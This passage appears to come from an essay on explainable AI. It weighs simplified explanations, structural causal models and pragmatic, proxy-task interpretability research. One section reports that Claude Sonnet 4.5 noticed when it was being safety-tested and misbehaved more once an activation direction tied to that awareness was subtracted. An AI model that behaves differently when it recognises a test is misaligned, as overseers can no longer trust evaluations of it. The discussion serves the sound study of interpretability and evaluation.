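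One of his reasons is that true explanations of a neural network's individual decisions cannot be found. He writes that nobody can trace its successes and failures to particular causal paths, partly because training involves randomness. This is too pessimistic, since engineers can change any part of a trained network and rerun it. A true account of the decision exists, but it may be far too long to follow.

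There is still a good reason to simplify, but a simplification needs checking against the truth. The predictor described earlier gives a score that rises with income up to 58 and then falls. The statement "a higher income means a higher score" is therefore false, but it helps someone who earns 45 and harms someone who earns 59. Nobody can tell whether it will help or harm without knowing how the predictor really behaves. Páez mentions a moderate position that seems easier to defend, on which the central statements must be true and only the details may be false.

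His other reasons concern the audience. A doctor doesn't need to become a computer scientist, and two people with the same information may reasonably differ over whether to trust a predictor because their goals and risks differ. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) similarly distinguishes the correct answer to a question from a good answer for a particular audience, and holds that XAI needs good answers. But the two standards can be compatible. Freiesleben and König separate what counts as an explanation at all, which is a matter for conceptual analysis, from which explanation is good for a given person, which requires studies of people. A causal model is relevant mainly to the first question.

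Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl take a similarly pluralist view of the field itself in *Social Construction of XAI* (2024), arguing that different groups mean different things by explainability and that it is too early to force a single definition on them. This is a reason to doubt that Karimi's six questions cover everything people want, but each question could still have a correct answer.

Bordt and colleagues object to the comparison with human explanations. They expect most explanation methods to remain tools for experts, like p-values, and think that broad aims such as trust or understanding have misdirected the field.

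### Questions that an SCM may not express

Karimi himself discusses a different objection, that people don't think in SCMs. They rely on intuitive theories, such as one in which physical objects have weight, push one another and take up space. Someone who watches two billiard balls collide can easily ask what would have happened if one of them hadn't been there, but an SCM whose variables are the balls' positions and speeds has no value for "absent". People also ask what would have happened if a reasonable person had been in charge, and it is hard to see which variable that would change.

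Karimi replies that researchers could add more abstract layers to SCMs, and he accepts that this work is unfinished and that other tools may be necessary. The billiard balls don't seem a serious obstacle, since one can add a variable for whether each ball is on the table. The reasonable person is harder to handle, because deciding whether a reasonable loan officer would have approved the applicant is partly a judgement about how officers ought to behave. Once someone has made that judgement, they can use an SCM to work out its consequences.

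### Success on a test task

Some interpretability researchers no longer treat a correct account of a network as the main goal. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues said they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. They measure progress with proxy tasks, which have a clear result and stand in for the real goal. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a language model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

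The main example comes from the AI company Anthropic. Its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in a set of safety tests, but it was good at noticing when it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in the network's activations associated with this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They learned that the original result was unreliable without needing a full account of how the model recognises tests.

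Proxy tasks also gave disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 working on. Sparse autoencoders re-describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features that people can hopefully interpret. The team had mostly judged them by how accurately they reproduced the activations and how few features they used. But when researchers tested probes built on these features on unfamiliar data, the probes mostly did no better.

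Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if there is reason to expect it to carry over to the real goal. Several accounts of how a network works internally may explain success on the proxy but predict different results elsewhere. In the Anthropic example, subtracting the direction might have removed the model's awareness of being tested, or it might have disturbed something else that normally prevents misbehaviour. The figure of 8 per cent is a good guide to how the model behaves when nobody is testing it only if the subtraction removed that awareness. Researchers need further interventions to tell these two effects apart, and they need to know which possibilities each intervention rules out.

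The pragmatic researchers partly accept this, since they advise choosing a proxy only if success on it would change one's mind about progress towards the real goal. Joshi and colleagues grant that methods without such guarantees may be good enough for exploration. They are right that we need a reason to expect success on a proxy to carry over to the real goal, but that reason doesn't always have to be a causal account of the network. A bank can trust its predictor's error rate on next month's applicants if they resemble last month's, without knowing why anyone defaults. That resemblance is no longer enough when the applicants change, or when a language model behaves differently because it recognises a test.
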